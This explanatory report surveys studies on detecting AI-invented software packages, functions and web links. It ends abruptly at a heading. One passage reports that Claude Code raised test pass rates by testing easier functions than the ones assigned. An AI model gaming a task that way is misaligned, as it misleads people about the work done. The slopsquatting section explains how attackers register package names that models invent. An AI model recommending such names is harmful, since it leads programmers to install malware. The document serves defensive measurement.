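A program that uses somebody else's software usually names it in two places. An install command, such as `pip install requests`, fetches the package from a registry, and an import statement, such as `import requests`, loads it into the program. Python programmers mostly install packages from PyPI, which has about 857,000 names, and JavaScript programmers from npm, which has about 4.2 million. A lookup returns 200 if the name has an entry and 404 if it doesn't, as on CourtListener. But a 404 is much stronger evidence here, because nobody can install a package from a registry that has no entry for it.

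### How often models invent packages

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave nearly 40,000 programming requests to each of five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. About half of the requests came from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and a language model wrote the rest. The models produced 199,840 responses, half in Python and half in JavaScript. A program then extracted the package names from the install commands and import statements in the responses.

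The November 2026 version of the study checks each doubtful name in two independent ways. For Python, it uses two PyPI interfaces, and for JavaScript, npm and another package database, deps.dev. A name counts as absent only if both methods return 404 in two rounds of lookups at least 12 hours apart. If a lookup fails or the methods disagree, the name counts as unknown. None of the 14,821 requests ran into a server error or a rate limit.

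| Model | Invented share of Python mentions | Invented share of JavaScript mentions | Invented share of all mentions | Responses with an invented package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.38% | 2.04% | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.13% | 1.67% | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.64% | 2.74% | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.51% | 2.93% | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.95% | 2.67% | 5.02% | 2.15% |

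GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate per mention but the lowest per response. It gave no usable code for 31.5 percent of the requests, and a response without code can't include an invented package. Churilov ran it at its lowest reasoning setting to save money, so its results may not be typical.

Churilov took the requests from an earlier study by Spracklen and colleagues, which tested 16 models from 2023 and 2024. Invented packages made up an average of 5.2 percent of package mentions by commercial models and 21.7 percent by open-source ones. The best model, GPT-4 Turbo, had a rate of 3.59 percent, almost the same as Claude Haiku 4.5's in Churilov's study. The clearest change is that DeepSeek V3.2, whose weights anyone can download, now does about as well as the commercial models. It was the only open model Churilov tested, so smaller ones may still do much worse. Churilov also didn't test agents,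 which can run an install command and see it fail.

### How checking errors inflated the rates

Earlier versions of Churilov's study reported rates of invented names of 4.6 to 6.1 percent. They compared names with saved lists from 2025 and could not recognize import names that differ from package names. For each model, the new checks removed about a fifth of the mentions previously counted as invented. The total across all five models fell from 7,955 to 6,363.

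| Reason for removing a mention | Mentions removed |
|---|---|
| It was the import name of a real package | 906 |
| No registry would accept the name | 305 |
| The package already existed when the model named it | 299 |
| The lookups left its status unknown | 75 |
| Other | 7 |

No registry would accept certain package names, such as those with spaces or line breaks.

Import names caused more than half of the errors. To use OpenCV, a library for processing images, a Python programmer installs `opencv-python` but writes `import cv2`. A checker that looks up `cv2` on PyPI and finds nothing will report that correct code uses an invented package. But `pip install cv2` would be a mistake, so the checker has to record whether the name came from an import statement or an install command.

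Churilov used a table of about 1,157 import names and the packages they belong to. If a name appeared only in import statements and the table linked it to a real package, Churilov no longer counted it as invented. If the name also appeared in an install command, it remained a suspected invention. The table doesn't cover every package, so the new rates of invented names probably still include a few correct imports.

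This kind of error is especially likely to affect names that several models produce, because models trained on similar code should produce many of the same names, including correct ones. An earlier version of the study listed 121 Python names that all five models had supposedly invented, and 26 of them were correct import names.

In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) describe similar problems with a detector they built for small models that run on a programmer's own computer. The detector prompts the model again if it finds a suspicious package, and gives up after a second failure. The first version searched the whole response for package names and picked up ordinary words such as "github" and abbreviations such as `np`, which programmers use for the package NumPy. This version gave up on 79 percent of requests.

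The share fell to 57 percent when Raj and Sahu restricted the search to code and improved the extraction, then to 30 percent after they added a table of 24 import names and fixed a software mismatch. They used somewhat different requests for each version, so these figures give only a rough idea of how much each change helped.

Their detector consults the table only after a 404, so that an attacker who registers `cv2` can't benefit from the good reputation of `opencv-python`. But programmers install the image library Pillow and import it as `PIL`, and PyPI has a separate entry called `pil`. The lookup succeeds, so the detector never consults the table, and a second check flags the entry because its details look suspicious. This happened 36 times in the main experiment, and some of the flagged code was probably correct.

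Checkers can also mistake a real part of a library for an invented package. Rust programmers call their packages *crates*, and *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) found that more than half of the crates that models seemed to invent were real modules, which are named sections of a library. For example, a model might use `HashMap` without the line that loads it from Rust's standard library. The program won't compile until someone adds that line, even though `HashMap` exists.

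Invented packages can be very rare once a checker handles import names correctly. Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026), in *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*, gave six models 189 ordinary Python tasks and found almost no invented packages, so they had to add 100 requests about obscure or nonexistent libraries to test their detector properly.

In Churilov's study, invented packages made up 2 to 3 percent of package mentions in answers to Stack Overflow questions and about 5 percent in answers to requests written by a language model. The overall rates of 3.6 to 5.0 percent therefore apply to this mixture of requests, and programmers who mostly use well-known libraries will probably see fewer invented packages.

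### Why the date of the lookup matters

Churilov's models wrote their code in April 2026, but the final lookups were in November. By then, 25 of the 2,282 names that the models had invented belonged to real packages. A November lookup alone would have counted those names as correct, even though trying to install them in April would have failed. The saved lists from 2025 caused the opposite error. They lacked newer packages, so real names were counted as invented.

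To avoid both errors, Churilov compared the date each package first appeared with the date of the response. The npm registry records this date. For PyPI, Churilov used the date of the oldest file still available, which could be too late if the developers had deleted earlier files. Some names remained unknown because the registry had removed the package and its creation date was no longer available.

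This rule is for measuring how often models invent things, but a programmer about to install a package needs to know what the registry contains now.

### Functions depend on the version

Code can import a real package and then call a function the package doesn't have. It can also call a real function with an invented *parameter*, a named option such as `color` in a drawing function. The package's own code is the registry for checking these names.

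Qiskit, IBM's package for programming quantum computers, used to include a module called `qiskit.pulse`. According to *Benchmarking API Drift in LLM-Generated Quantum Code Across Successive SDK Versions* (2026), version 1.3, released in November 2024, still had the module but marked it as deprecated, which warns programmers that it may be removed. Version 2.0 removed it in March 2025.

Suppose a chatbot writes `from qiskit import pulse` and then calls `pulse.build()`. With version 1.3 installed, the function exists. With version 2.0, the program stops at the first line because that version has no `pulse` module. A PyPI lookup for `qiskit` finds the package in both cases, so it can't reveal the problem. A checker has to identify the version the programmer uses and look inside it.

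`pulse.build()` was a real function when people wrote much of the code in the chatbot's training data, so it would be misleading to say that the chatbot invented it. A checker that looks only at the newest version can't tell an outdated name from one that never existed. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues, 2026) gives `use_line_collection` as an example of an imaginary parameter in the plotting library Matplotlib, but some older releases seem to have accepted it.

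*GitChameleon 2.0* (2025) tests whether models can write code for a particular version of a library. Its 328 problems involve 26 Python libraries, in versions released between 2014 and 2023. The benchmark installs the required version and runs the model's code against hidden tests. This can also catch a function that kept its name but changed its behavior, which a list of names would miss.

### Compilers as registries

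In *statically typed* languages such as Rust and Java, the code declares what type each object has and which functions each type offers. The compiler, which translates the code into a form a computer can run, looks up every function call in those declarations and checks that it has the right number and types of arguments (the values passed to the function). If a function isn't in the installed version of a library, the compiler reports an error. This check is exact for ordinary calls, because the declarations list every function the program could use.

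*Generative Compilation* (Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on writing small Rust programs with library functions that had recently changed. Without help, 52 percent of Claude Opus 4.8's programs failed to compile. When the researchers sent the compiler's error messages back to the model and let it try again, the failure rate fell to 7 percent. The failure rate of the smallest model, Qwen 9B, fell from 90 percent to 43 percent.

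These figures include every kind of compiler error, so they don't show how often the models invented functions. Type mismatches were the most common kind in the researchers' breakdown of errors across this test and a translation task.

The researchers also built a tool that checks a program while the model is still writing it. The tool fills the unfinished parts with placeholders so that an ordinary compiler can process the code, and it stops the model when it finds a mistake. With this tool, all of Claude Opus 4.8's programs compiled, but 13 percent still failed their tests. A compiler can confirm that the functions exist, but not that the model has chosen the right ones.

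A missing function is hard to detect in an unfinished program because the model may define it further down, so the tool often can't report one until the end of the file. It found half of all errors within three lines of the mistake. In the slowest quarter of cases, the average delay was 99 lines, and about nine in ten of those cases involved a missing name, import, method or function.

### Checking against the documentation

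A compiler usually needs a complete project, but a chatbot often provides only a fragment. *Hallucination Inspector* (Tileria, Pârțachi and colleagues, 2026) checks fragments of Android code against the official list of Android's classes, methods and constants. The program first turns the code into a *syntax tree*, a structured outline that includes which method the code calls on which object. It then looks up each name in the list.

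In one example, a model had to replace an outdated way of setting up audio playback. It used the constant `CONTENT_TYPE_STREAM`, which doesn't exist, so a direct lookup catches the error. It also called `setStreamType` on a `Builder` object. According to Tileria and colleagues, that method belongs to an older class, so a search for the name alone would find it and miss the error. The checking program therefore has to work out the object's type and search only that type's methods. In a chain of calls, it uses the official list to find the type each call returns before checking the next one.

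The researchers tested the program on two older open models' attempts at the same 51 updates to outdated code. They found 80 invented names, and detecting 53 of them required knowing the object's type. The program never flagged a valid update. It caught 73 percent of one model's updates that contained inventions and 90 percent of the other's. It mostly missed calls that used a real method name with the wrong types of arguments.

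GPT-5-mini judged the same updates without the list and did much worse. Its recall was 67 percent for one model and 56 percent for the other, and between a third and a half of its flags were wrong.

### Why Python can be checked only in part

Python doesn't require programmers to declare types, and a program can add attributes to an object while it runs. An attribute is anything that code can reach by writing a dot and a name after an object. In pandas, a library for working with tables, `sales.price` works if the table `sales` has a column called "price". If the program loads the table from a file, a checker that reads only the code can't determine whether `sales.price` exists.

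Types can also depend on the data. Selecting one column from a pandas table can produce a different type of object, with different methods, than selecting two. Tools such as Mypy and Pyright try to infer types from the code and from developers' optional notes on what functions accept and return. If those notes are vague or missing, the tools have to guess the type or let the code pass.

Miranda-Pena and colleagues tested both tools, along with a checker they built from library documentation, on Python code from six mostly older models. Depending on the model and the set of tasks, the tools flagged between 14 and 85 percent of the programs that failed because of an apparently invented library feature.

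The researchers then examined a sample of 600 failures by hand, including whether Mypy or Pyright had flagged the code for the right reason.

| Set of tasks | Flagged by either tool | Flagged for the right reason | Could be caught in principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| DS-1000 | 57% | 38% | 77% |
| ODEX | 19% | 4% | 70.5% |
| BigCodeBench | 23% | 10% | 48.5% |

Many of the flags were therefore correct only by luck, because the tool had reported something other than the program's actual fault. The last column is the researchers' estimate of what better tools of the same kind could achieve. The remaining failures often had causes that no checker could find in the code, such as a request that left out what the data would look like. In ODEX and BigCodeBench, more than a third of the failures came from ambiguous requests, so it seems unfair to call every failure a hallucination.

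The tools also flagged a lot of working code. On BigCodeBench, only 34 percent of the GPT-4 programs that Pyright flagged had an error.

Khati, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Deterministic AST Analysis*, use a more direct method. Their program loads the installed library, records its version number, and lists its functions. It then compares each call in the model's code with that list. If the code calls `pd.read_exel`, which doesn't exist, the program suggests the closest real name.

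The researchers tested the checker on 200 short pieces of code, 161 of which contained errors. It caught 141 of the 161 and didn't flag any of the 39 good ones. That is a good result, but 39 is a small sample. A checker that wrongly flagged 5 percent of good code would still have about a one in seven chance of flagging none of the 39. The researchers also chose the faulty examples to match the kinds of error the checker looks for, so it would probably catch a smaller share of errors in ordinary code.

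The program corrected 124 of the 161 faulty examples. In some of the others, it substituted a real function that did the wrong job. For example, it changed the misspelled `np.arrya` to `np.array`, which creates a list of numbers, when the task required `np.mean`, which calculates an average.

Models also often choose the wrong function or use a function incorrectly. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that Zhuo and colleagues labeled 3,892 errors involving methods and 2,560 involving parameters in Python and Java code written by models. Checking names against a list of valid ones can catch only the errors in which the name is invalid.

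### Private code that the model hasn't seen

Most software projects also contain functions that their own developers wrote, and a model may never have seen them. *XREPOTEST* (Le Quang, Cao Van et al., 2026) asked 14 models to write tests for 3,642 functions from real projects in five programming languages. At first, the models saw little more than the function being tested. Calls to nonexistent or unavailable functions and libraries were the main cause of failure in 48 percent of attempts in Rust and Julia, 42 percent in Ruby, 36 percent in PHP and 19 percent in Go. These rates are high partly because the models had to guess what the rest of the project contained.

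Showing the models the whole file reduced the share to 36 percent in Rust and 14 percent in Go. It made almost no difference in Ruby, and the share rose slightly in Julia and by five percentage points in PHP. Rust and Go are the two statically typed languages in the test, so their files may make it clearer which functions a model can use.

An agent can look up the missing names itself. On a smaller set of tasks, Le Quang and colleagues gave Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, access to the whole project and let it run and fix its tests. The share of passing tests rose from 43 to 98 percent in Go and from 38.5 to 72 percent in Rust. In PHP, it rose from 48 to 60 percent, but the share of tests that directly called the function they were meant to test fell from 99 to 28 percent. The agent had often written tests for easier functions that existed in the project instead.

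## How can a dead web address be told from one that never existed?

The closest thing to a registry for web pages is each site's own server, which covers only current pages. A request for a page returns the same kind of status code as a lookup on CourtListener or PyPI, but a 404 is harder to interpret. The page could have moved, its owner could have deleted it, or a chatbot could have made up the address. MDN's *404 Not Found*, a reference page for web developers, also lists mistyped addresses as a common cause.

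Servers can also return a 404 for a page that exists. The 2022 standard for HTTP, the rules that browsers and servers follow, allows this when a server is "not willing to disclose that one exists", as quoted in Parlov's documentation. Queensland Government's *HTTP status references* uses 404 for four situations: a page under review, a page whose existence is secret, an address with no page, and an address where nobody is sure whether a page ever existed. A 410 means that the owner permanently removed the page, but many deleted pages return a 404 instead.

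Other errors are even less informative about whether a page exists or ever did. A 403 means the server refuses access, and a 429 means it has received too many requests. Many sites return these codes to programs while allowing people to view the page, so a page that fails an automated check may open normally in a browser.

Telling the two apart is a practical problem because real pages often disappear, which is known as *link rot*. Pew Research Center (2024) collected old web pages and tried to open them again. Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026), which re-examines the data, reports Pew's main result that 38 percent of pages from 2013 were inaccessible a decade later. A chatbot that searches the web with an out-of-date index will therefore cite some dead pages without inventing anything.

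### Looking for a snapshot

The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine stores dated copies of web pages, called snapshots. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) use it in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* to separate dead addresses from invented ones. Their program first requests only a page's status, then makes a full request if the server rejects the first. They call an address *non-resolving* if the connection fails or the server returns any error except a 403, which usually comes from a site that blocks robots.

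The program then looks up each non-resolving address in the Wayback Machine. It labels the address *stale* if it finds a snapshot from any date and *hallucinated* if it finds none. The hallucinated rate is therefore the non-resolving rate minus the stale rate.

Rao and colleagues applied this method to answers that ten systems available in 2025 gave to 100 research questions in Chinese and English. Two of the systems were *deep research agents*, which run many searches and write a long report. The others used a simpler web search.

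| System | Addresses | Non-resolving | Stale | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 641 | 7.8% | 4.8% | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1,735 | 8.5% | 5.2% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 6.6% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2,433 | 5.4% | 0.8% | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,609 | 5.9% | 1.1% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 0% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 0% | 7.4% |
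| GPT-4o mini with search | 402 | 8.7% | 0% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 0% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 5.2% | 13.3% |

The ten systems gave 23,269 addresses in all. The paper's headline total of 53,090 probably includes addresses from some of the 13 systems the researchers excluded.

The two deep research agents had a combined hallucinated rate of 10.7 percent, compared with 4.8 percent for the other eight systems. But about nine-tenths of the agents' hallucinated addresses came from Gemini, and OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than most of the simpler systems. Rao and colleagues couldn't see inside either system, but they suggest that OpenAI's agent may cite only pages it has visited, while Gemini's may blend parts of several real addresses into a new one.

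Four OpenAI models had no stale addresses. About 109 of their addresses failed, and none had a snapshot, so Rao and colleagues conclude that the models invented them all. This is plausible, because dozens should have had snapshots if they were ordinary dead pages. But a formatting problem could produce the same pattern. If the addresses ended in a tracking code or a stray bracket, they might not match the archive's records, much as extra text attached to real DOIs caused errors in İlter's first audit.

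In a second test, researchers put 2,177 questions from experts in 32 fields to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. Of the 168,021 web addresses they collected, 8.2 percent did not resolve, ranging from 5.4 percent in business to 11.4 percent in theology. Claude's rate for medical questions was 17.4 percent. The addresses came from the output of each company's search tool, so the failures probably reflect outdated search results more than invention by the models.

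### Are these rates lower bounds?

Rao and colleagues call their rates of hallucinated addresses conservative lower bounds. But the Wayback Machine doesn't have every page, and a dead page that it never copied counts as hallucinated, which raises the rates. The researchers acknowledge this error but believe that other errors, which lower the rates, outweigh it.

The size of the error depends on how many dead pages have no snapshot. *How Much of the Web Is Archived?* (Ainsworth, AlSum and colleagues, 2012) estimated that 35 to 90 percent of the web was archived, depending on the sample. The Internet Archive has newer figures for 5.4 million addresses from Pew's study. Of these, 26 percent were dead, 16 percent with a snapshot and 10 percent without, so about 38 percent of the dead pages had no snapshot. In a subset of general web pages, the share was about half.

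Let *u* be the share of dead pages without a snapshot and *s* a system's stale rate. The real pages that the method wrongly counts as hallucinated should then make up about

*s* × *u* / (1 − *u*)

of the system's addresses. For OpenAI's agent, *s* is 6.6 percent. If *u* is 38 percent, the formula gives 4.1 percent, which is more than the agent's whole hallucinated rate of 3.5 percent. The agent may have invented no addresses at all. The same goes for the two Claude models, for which the formula gives 3.0 and about 3.3 percent. Gemini's agent would still have a rate of about 10 percent, and the four OpenAI models with no stale addresses would keep their full rates.

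Pages that search tools find may be better known, and so better archived, than those in Pew's sample. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) has data that can help check this. It covers conversations that 613 people had with ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, along with the search results behind the answers. ChatGPT cited 159,580 addresses that its search tool had returned. Of these, 5,756 later led to a 404 or 410 error, and 3,190 of those (55 percent) had no archived snapshot.

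The method labels all 3,190 as hallucinated, although ChatGPT almost certainly didn't invent addresses that came from its search tool. Most were probably real pages that had disappeared. ChatGPT cited another 8,930 addresses that weren't in its search results, and the method labels only 0.97 percent of them as hallucinated, compared with 2 percent of those from the search tool. If the label mainly measured invention, the rate should be higher for addresses that weren't in the search results. With *u* at 55 percent, the rate for Gemini's agent would fall to about 7 percent.

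The archive's coverage of news may also be getting worse, which could leave more real articles without a snapshot. Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026) describes publishers blocking the archive because they fear that AI companies will take training data from it. Techdirt's *Preserving The Web Is Not The Problem. Losing It Is* (2026) lists The Guardian, The New York Times and Reddit among the sites that limit or block it.

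The Wayback Machine's automatic lookup can return an empty result even when a snapshot exists. Its manual, the Internet Archive's *Wayback Machine APIs* (2013), explains that an empty result means "not archived or currently not accessible". A program that relies on this result can't tell whether a snapshot is missing or just inaccessible at the moment.

### What the browser audit found

Rao and colleagues base part of their case on addresses that their free checking tool, urlhealth, couldn't classify. According to its PyPI page, the tool labels an address live if it returns a 200, dead if it returns a 404 but has a snapshot, likely hallucinated if it returns a 404 and has no snapshot, and unknown otherwise. About 20 percent of addresses in a baseline sample from the expert questions were unknown, mostly because they returned 403s or 429s.

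The researchers sampled 600 of these unknown addresses, 200 from each model, and opened them in a headless browser, which loads pages like an ordinary browser but without displaying them on a screen.

| Original failure | Addresses | Page loaded | Blocked | Dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 403, access refused | 383 | 15.9% | 83.8% | 0.3% |
| 429, too many requests | 110 | 99.1% | 0% | 0.9% |
| Connection error | 65 | 21.5% | 30.8% | 47.7% |
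| Other | 42 | 19.0% | 4.8% | 76.2% |
| All | 600 | 32.0% | 57.0% | 11.0% |

Rao and colleagues conclude that 89 percent of the unknown addresses are live or blocked, and say this supports the lower-bound claim. But if nearly all the excluded addresses are real, excluding them hides very few invented ones. The audit also shows that the main study's count of non-resolving addresses was too high. The study excluded 403s but counted 429s and connection errors as non-resolving, and the browser opened nearly all the pages behind the 429s.

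Reddit addresses are especially hard to check because Reddit limits automated requests. In the test with expert questions, the researchers counted them as live, and they made up 18 percent of GPT-5.1's addresses. The other test had 456 Reddit addresses. Most came from Gemini's agent, and they could be as much as 4 percent of its addresses. If Reddit rejected the requests to check them, some of the agent's 13.3 percent could be real Reddit pages without snapshots.

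The method might also miss some invented addresses. A blocked page shows that the site is working, but the site might block requests for invented addresses too. Some servers return a 200 status with an error message or their home page for any address, so an invented one passes as live. The Wayback Machine may have saved such a page, which would make an invented address look stale. Nobody has measured how often these things happen, so the published rates are best treated as rough estimates, probably too high for the systems with many stale addresses.

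Amani and colleagues are more cautious about what counts as a failure. They look for a snapshot only after a 404 or 410, and classify server errors, timeouts and blocked requests as unknown.

| Response | Rao and colleagues' main study | urlhealth | Amani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 404 | Check the archive | Check the archive | Check the archive |
| 410 | Check the archive | Unknown | Check the archive |
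| 403 | Excluded from failures | Unknown | Unknown |
| 429, server error or failed connection | Check the archive | Unknown | Unknown |

Under this scheme, 1.9 percent of all addresses cited by ChatGPT were classed as hallucinated, compared with 1.7 percent for DeepSeek, 1.2 percent for Claude and 0.3 percent for Grok. About a tenth of ChatGPT's addresses were classed as unknown. The hallucination rates are lower than most of Rao and colleagues', but the two studies used different questions, models and definitions. Amani and colleagues also call their rates a lower bound, though they add that an address without a snapshot is only likely to be hallucinated. Their results for search-tool addresses suggest that even "likely" is sometimes too strong.

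### Giving the checker to the models

Rao and colleagues also tested whether models could use urlhealth to correct their own links. They gave three models 435 of the expert questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 could search the web and call urlhealth while writing an answer, then replace or remove any link that failed. Google's software didn't allow both tools at once, so Gemini 2.5 Pro checked its links in a separate step after writing its answer.

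| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-resolving without the checker | 4.9% | 6.1% | 16.0% |
| Non-resolving in final answers with the checker | 0.8% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Dead or likely hallucinated, among all addresses proposed | 0.5% | 0.7% | 2.4% |
| Unknown, among all addresses proposed | 20.2% | 10.3% | 19.7% |
| Average rounds of checking | 4.1 | 1.6 | 2.5 |

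In the paper, GPT-5.1's hallucinated rate (1.8 percent) is higher than its non-resolving rate after correction (0.6 percent), even though every hallucinated address is also non-resolving, because the two rates cover different sets of addresses. The 1.8 percent, which is part of the 2.4 percent in the table, is the share of all addresses the model proposed along the way, while the 0.6 percent is the share of those in its final answers. GPT-5.1 evidently removed most of the bad addresses before it finished.

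This also explains Gemini's figures, but not Claude's. Claude's rate is higher in the final answers than among all proposed addresses. To produce that result, Claude would have had to keep nearly all its bad addresses and drop thousands of others, which seems unlikely, so the two sets of figures probably differ in some other way as well.

The improvement is large, but the comparison may exaggerate it. GPT-5.1 started at 16 percent, nearly double its 8.5 percent in the main study, even though urlhealth counts fewer kinds of response as failures. GPT-5.1 also gave only 11 addresses per question with the checker, compared with 46 in the main study, so it may have improved partly by citing less. And the models' answers were scored with urlhealth, the same tool the models had used, so an invented address on a site that blocks robots would have counted as unknown both times.

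A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, did much worse with the same tool. It called the checker but kept proposing addresses that the checker had already flagged, and 48 hallucinated addresses remained after as many as 14 rounds of correction. In its final answers, 7.5 percent of addresses still did not resolve. A developer could avoid this by having ordinary code delete any address that fails the check, though that would also delete the addresses of real pages that had gone offline.

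### What a working link shows

A 200 status code shows only that the server returned something. That could be a home page, an error message, or a page that the owner has completely rewritten since the model's search tool indexed it. Someone has to open the page and compare it with the citation to find out, and then read further to decide whether it supports the claim.

A working link also doesn't show that the model opened the page. Of the 8,930 addresses that ChatGPT cited from outside its search results, 89 percent worked. Many of them may have come from its training data, in which case it could cite a page without retrieving the current contents.

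If a page has changed or disappeared, an archived snapshot is often more useful than the live address. The Wayback Machine's lookup takes a date and returns the closest snapshot it has, so a reader can see roughly what the page contained when the chatbot cited it.

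## What happens when an invented name enters the registry?

Sometimes a model invents a name and somebody registers it later. A successful lookup can then be misleading, because people assume that the thing existed before the model learned its name. Suppose a chatbot invents a package name in April, somebody registers that name in May, and a programmer looks it up in June. The programmer will find a package, but the chatbot wasn't recommending that package, which didn't exist when it wrote the code. Invented court cases and papers can also get into databases this way, even without an attacker.

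### Slopsquatting

Slopsquatting means registering package names that language models tend to invent. It resembles an older attack called typosquatting, in which attackers register the names programmers are likely to type when they misspell a popular package.

In the slopsquatting attack Churilov describes, an attacker asks one or more models for code, notes which package names don't exist, and uploads a malicious package under each name. Later, a programmer asks a model a similar question, and the model's code includes one of the invented names. The programmer's installer fetches the attacker's package from the registry, and the malicious code runs on the programmer's computer.

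Anyone with an email address can upload packages to PyPI or npm for free, and neither registry reviews first uploads. The attacker doesn't have to contact the programmer or tamper with the model. The main expense is finding the invented names, and Churilov's survey of five models cost only about $1,160.

The attack works best with names that models invent repeatedly. All five models invented the same 104 names, so a malicious package with any one of those names could reach users of models from four companies. More than half of the 104 are one character away from the name of a real package, which makes them easy to overlook. Outsiders can't register all of them, because four are in a part of npm where only the owner can publish, and PyPI prohibits some names. Churilov sent PyPI's security team an earlier list with more than 100 Python names, and the team replied that only 41 were open to registration.

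Spracklen and colleagues point out that attackers could exploit other things that models predictably invent, such as web addresses. If a model keeps inventing the same address, someone could buy the domain and put a page there. A link checker would then report that the address works.

### A list that became public by accident

On 29 April 2026, Churilov sent the list to PyPI and to Socket, a software security company, intending to keep it private for a while. The next day, Churilov accidentally put it in a public code repository, where it stayed public until 7 November.

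This created a natural experiment. If publishing invented names attracts attackers, people should have registered the published names more often than similar unpublished ones. Churilov planned the comparison in writing before checking the registries. The main test compared published names with unpublished ones that four of the five models had invented, grouping names by length and how often they appeared.

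| Names | Number | Registered by November | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All published names | 104 | 1 | 1.0% |
| All unpublished names | 2,178 | 24 | 1.1% |
| Published names in the main test | 87 | 0 | 0% |
| Unpublished names in the main test | 101 | 2 | 2.0% |

Publication had no detectable effect, but the experiment could have missed a large one. If about 1 percent of names would have been registered anyway, the test could reliably detect an effect only if publication raised that share to about 10.5 percent.

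The paper's abstract reports a 95 percent confidence interval that excludes an increase of more than 2.5 percentage points, but that limit depends heavily on the two registrations in the small comparison group. The interval for all published and unpublished names extends to an increase of 4.2 points. The data are therefore consistent with publication having raised the rate from about 1 percent to 5 percent.

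The experiment is weak evidence that publishing lists of invented names is safe. Only 20 people or programs downloaded the archived copy, and one outsider made a public copy of the repository, so perhaps no attacker saw the list. PyPI's rules also prevented anyone from registering many of the published names. However, attackers can make their own lists fairly easily.

The overall registration rate, about 1 percent within six months, is more useful. One of the 25 newly registered packages contained malware, and npm removed it. Two others were empty, and the publisher of one said it was there to reserve the name. Churilov didn't inspect the remaining 22, so more of them may contain malware. Security researchers could also have registered some to protect the names, or developers could have happened to choose the same ones.

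At least 23 other names that the models suggested had hosted malware before the experiment. The models may not have invented these names, since their training data could include text from when the packages were available. Churilov calls such names natural targets for slopsquatting, but 13 of the 23 are on npm, which had replaced the malware with its own placeholders. Socket judged a name with such a placeholder to be safe from attackers. The other ten are on PyPI, where the packages are gone, so those names may be more of a concern.

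These results suggest that a successful lookup is still good evidence that a model didn't invent the package. If 5 percent of the packages that models mention are invented, and someone later registers 1 percent of those, only about one in 1,900 successful lookups will find a package whose name was invented. The true share could be higher, because attackers would presumably register the names that models invent most often. Even a rare failure matters, because a single malicious package can compromise a computer.

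### Does PyPI already contain half of the invented names?

Raj and Sahu report that their detector flagged package names as hallucinated 179 times, and that in 90 of those cases PyPI already had a package with that name. They conclude that about half of the packages small models invent are already on PyPI as "squats or low-quality lookalikes".

Raj and Sahu's figure is about fifty times higher than Churilov's, but the two studies measure different things. Churilov counted a registration only if the package appeared after a model had named it. Raj and Sahu counted any package their classifier flagged as suspicious, however old it was.

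Many of the 90 flags probably don't involve invented names. Six names account for 54 of them: `pil` (36 flags), `faiss` (10), `tabula` (4), `haystack` (2), `camelot` (1) and `skimage` (1). Each is the import name of a real library whose package has a different name. For example, the package scikit-image is imported as `skimage`. If the models used these names only in import statements, the code was correct.

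Two more flags were for `taskgraph`, which Raj and Sahu themselves identify as a Mozilla project. They acknowledge they haven't checked whether all the flagged packages are lookalikes or little-known legitimate projects. Their data doesn't show that anyone registered a package because a model had invented its name.

The classifier is a weak basis for calling a package suspicious. Two of its ten features, the number of maintainers and whether the package's page links to the code-sharing site GitHub, provide 82 percent of its signal. A rule that flagged packages with no maintainers and no GitHub link worked about as well as the full classifier. But Raj and Sahu note that PyPI's public interface shows a maintainer count of zero for nearly every project. In practice, the rule would mostly flag packages without a GitHub link, including many older ones.

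The classifier was almost perfect in testing, but the test set for each model had only 2 to 12 invented packages. A name with no PyPI entry also has no maintainers or GitHub link, so recognizing such names wouldn't show that the classifier can tell a malicious package from a neglected one.

Raj and Sahu are still right that a lookup alone can't stop slopsquatting, so a checker also has to look at the package's details.

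### What a package's details can show

Three details are especially relevant to whether a package is the one the model seemed to mean.

| Detail | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Whether the package existed when the model could have learned about it | An attacker can take over an abandoned package, and new legitimate packages look suspicious |
| Maintainers | Whether the developers of the expected software publish the package | An attacker can create several accounts, and many good packages have only one maintainer |
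| Linked repository | Whether the package has a public development history | An attacker can link to someone else's project, and some good packages have no link |

A package's age is probably the most useful check, because the registry itself records upload dates. Without a search tool, a model can't know about a package that appeared after its training data ended. If it names one anyway, the match is either a coincidence or a trap. All 25 names in Churilov's study that people later registered would fail this test.

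The disadvantage is that new legitimate packages would fail too. Raj and Sahu expect their classifier to distrust such packages for months. A checker could ask the programmer to confirm a new package instead of blocking it.

A repository link is much easier to fake, because whoever uploads the package supplies the link. Raj and Sahu say that realistic details might fool their classifier, but they didn't test this. A checker could follow the link and see whether the project's own installation instructions name the package. That would expose an attacker who only linked to a famous project, but not one who built a convincing fake repository.

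### A fake case in the legal databases

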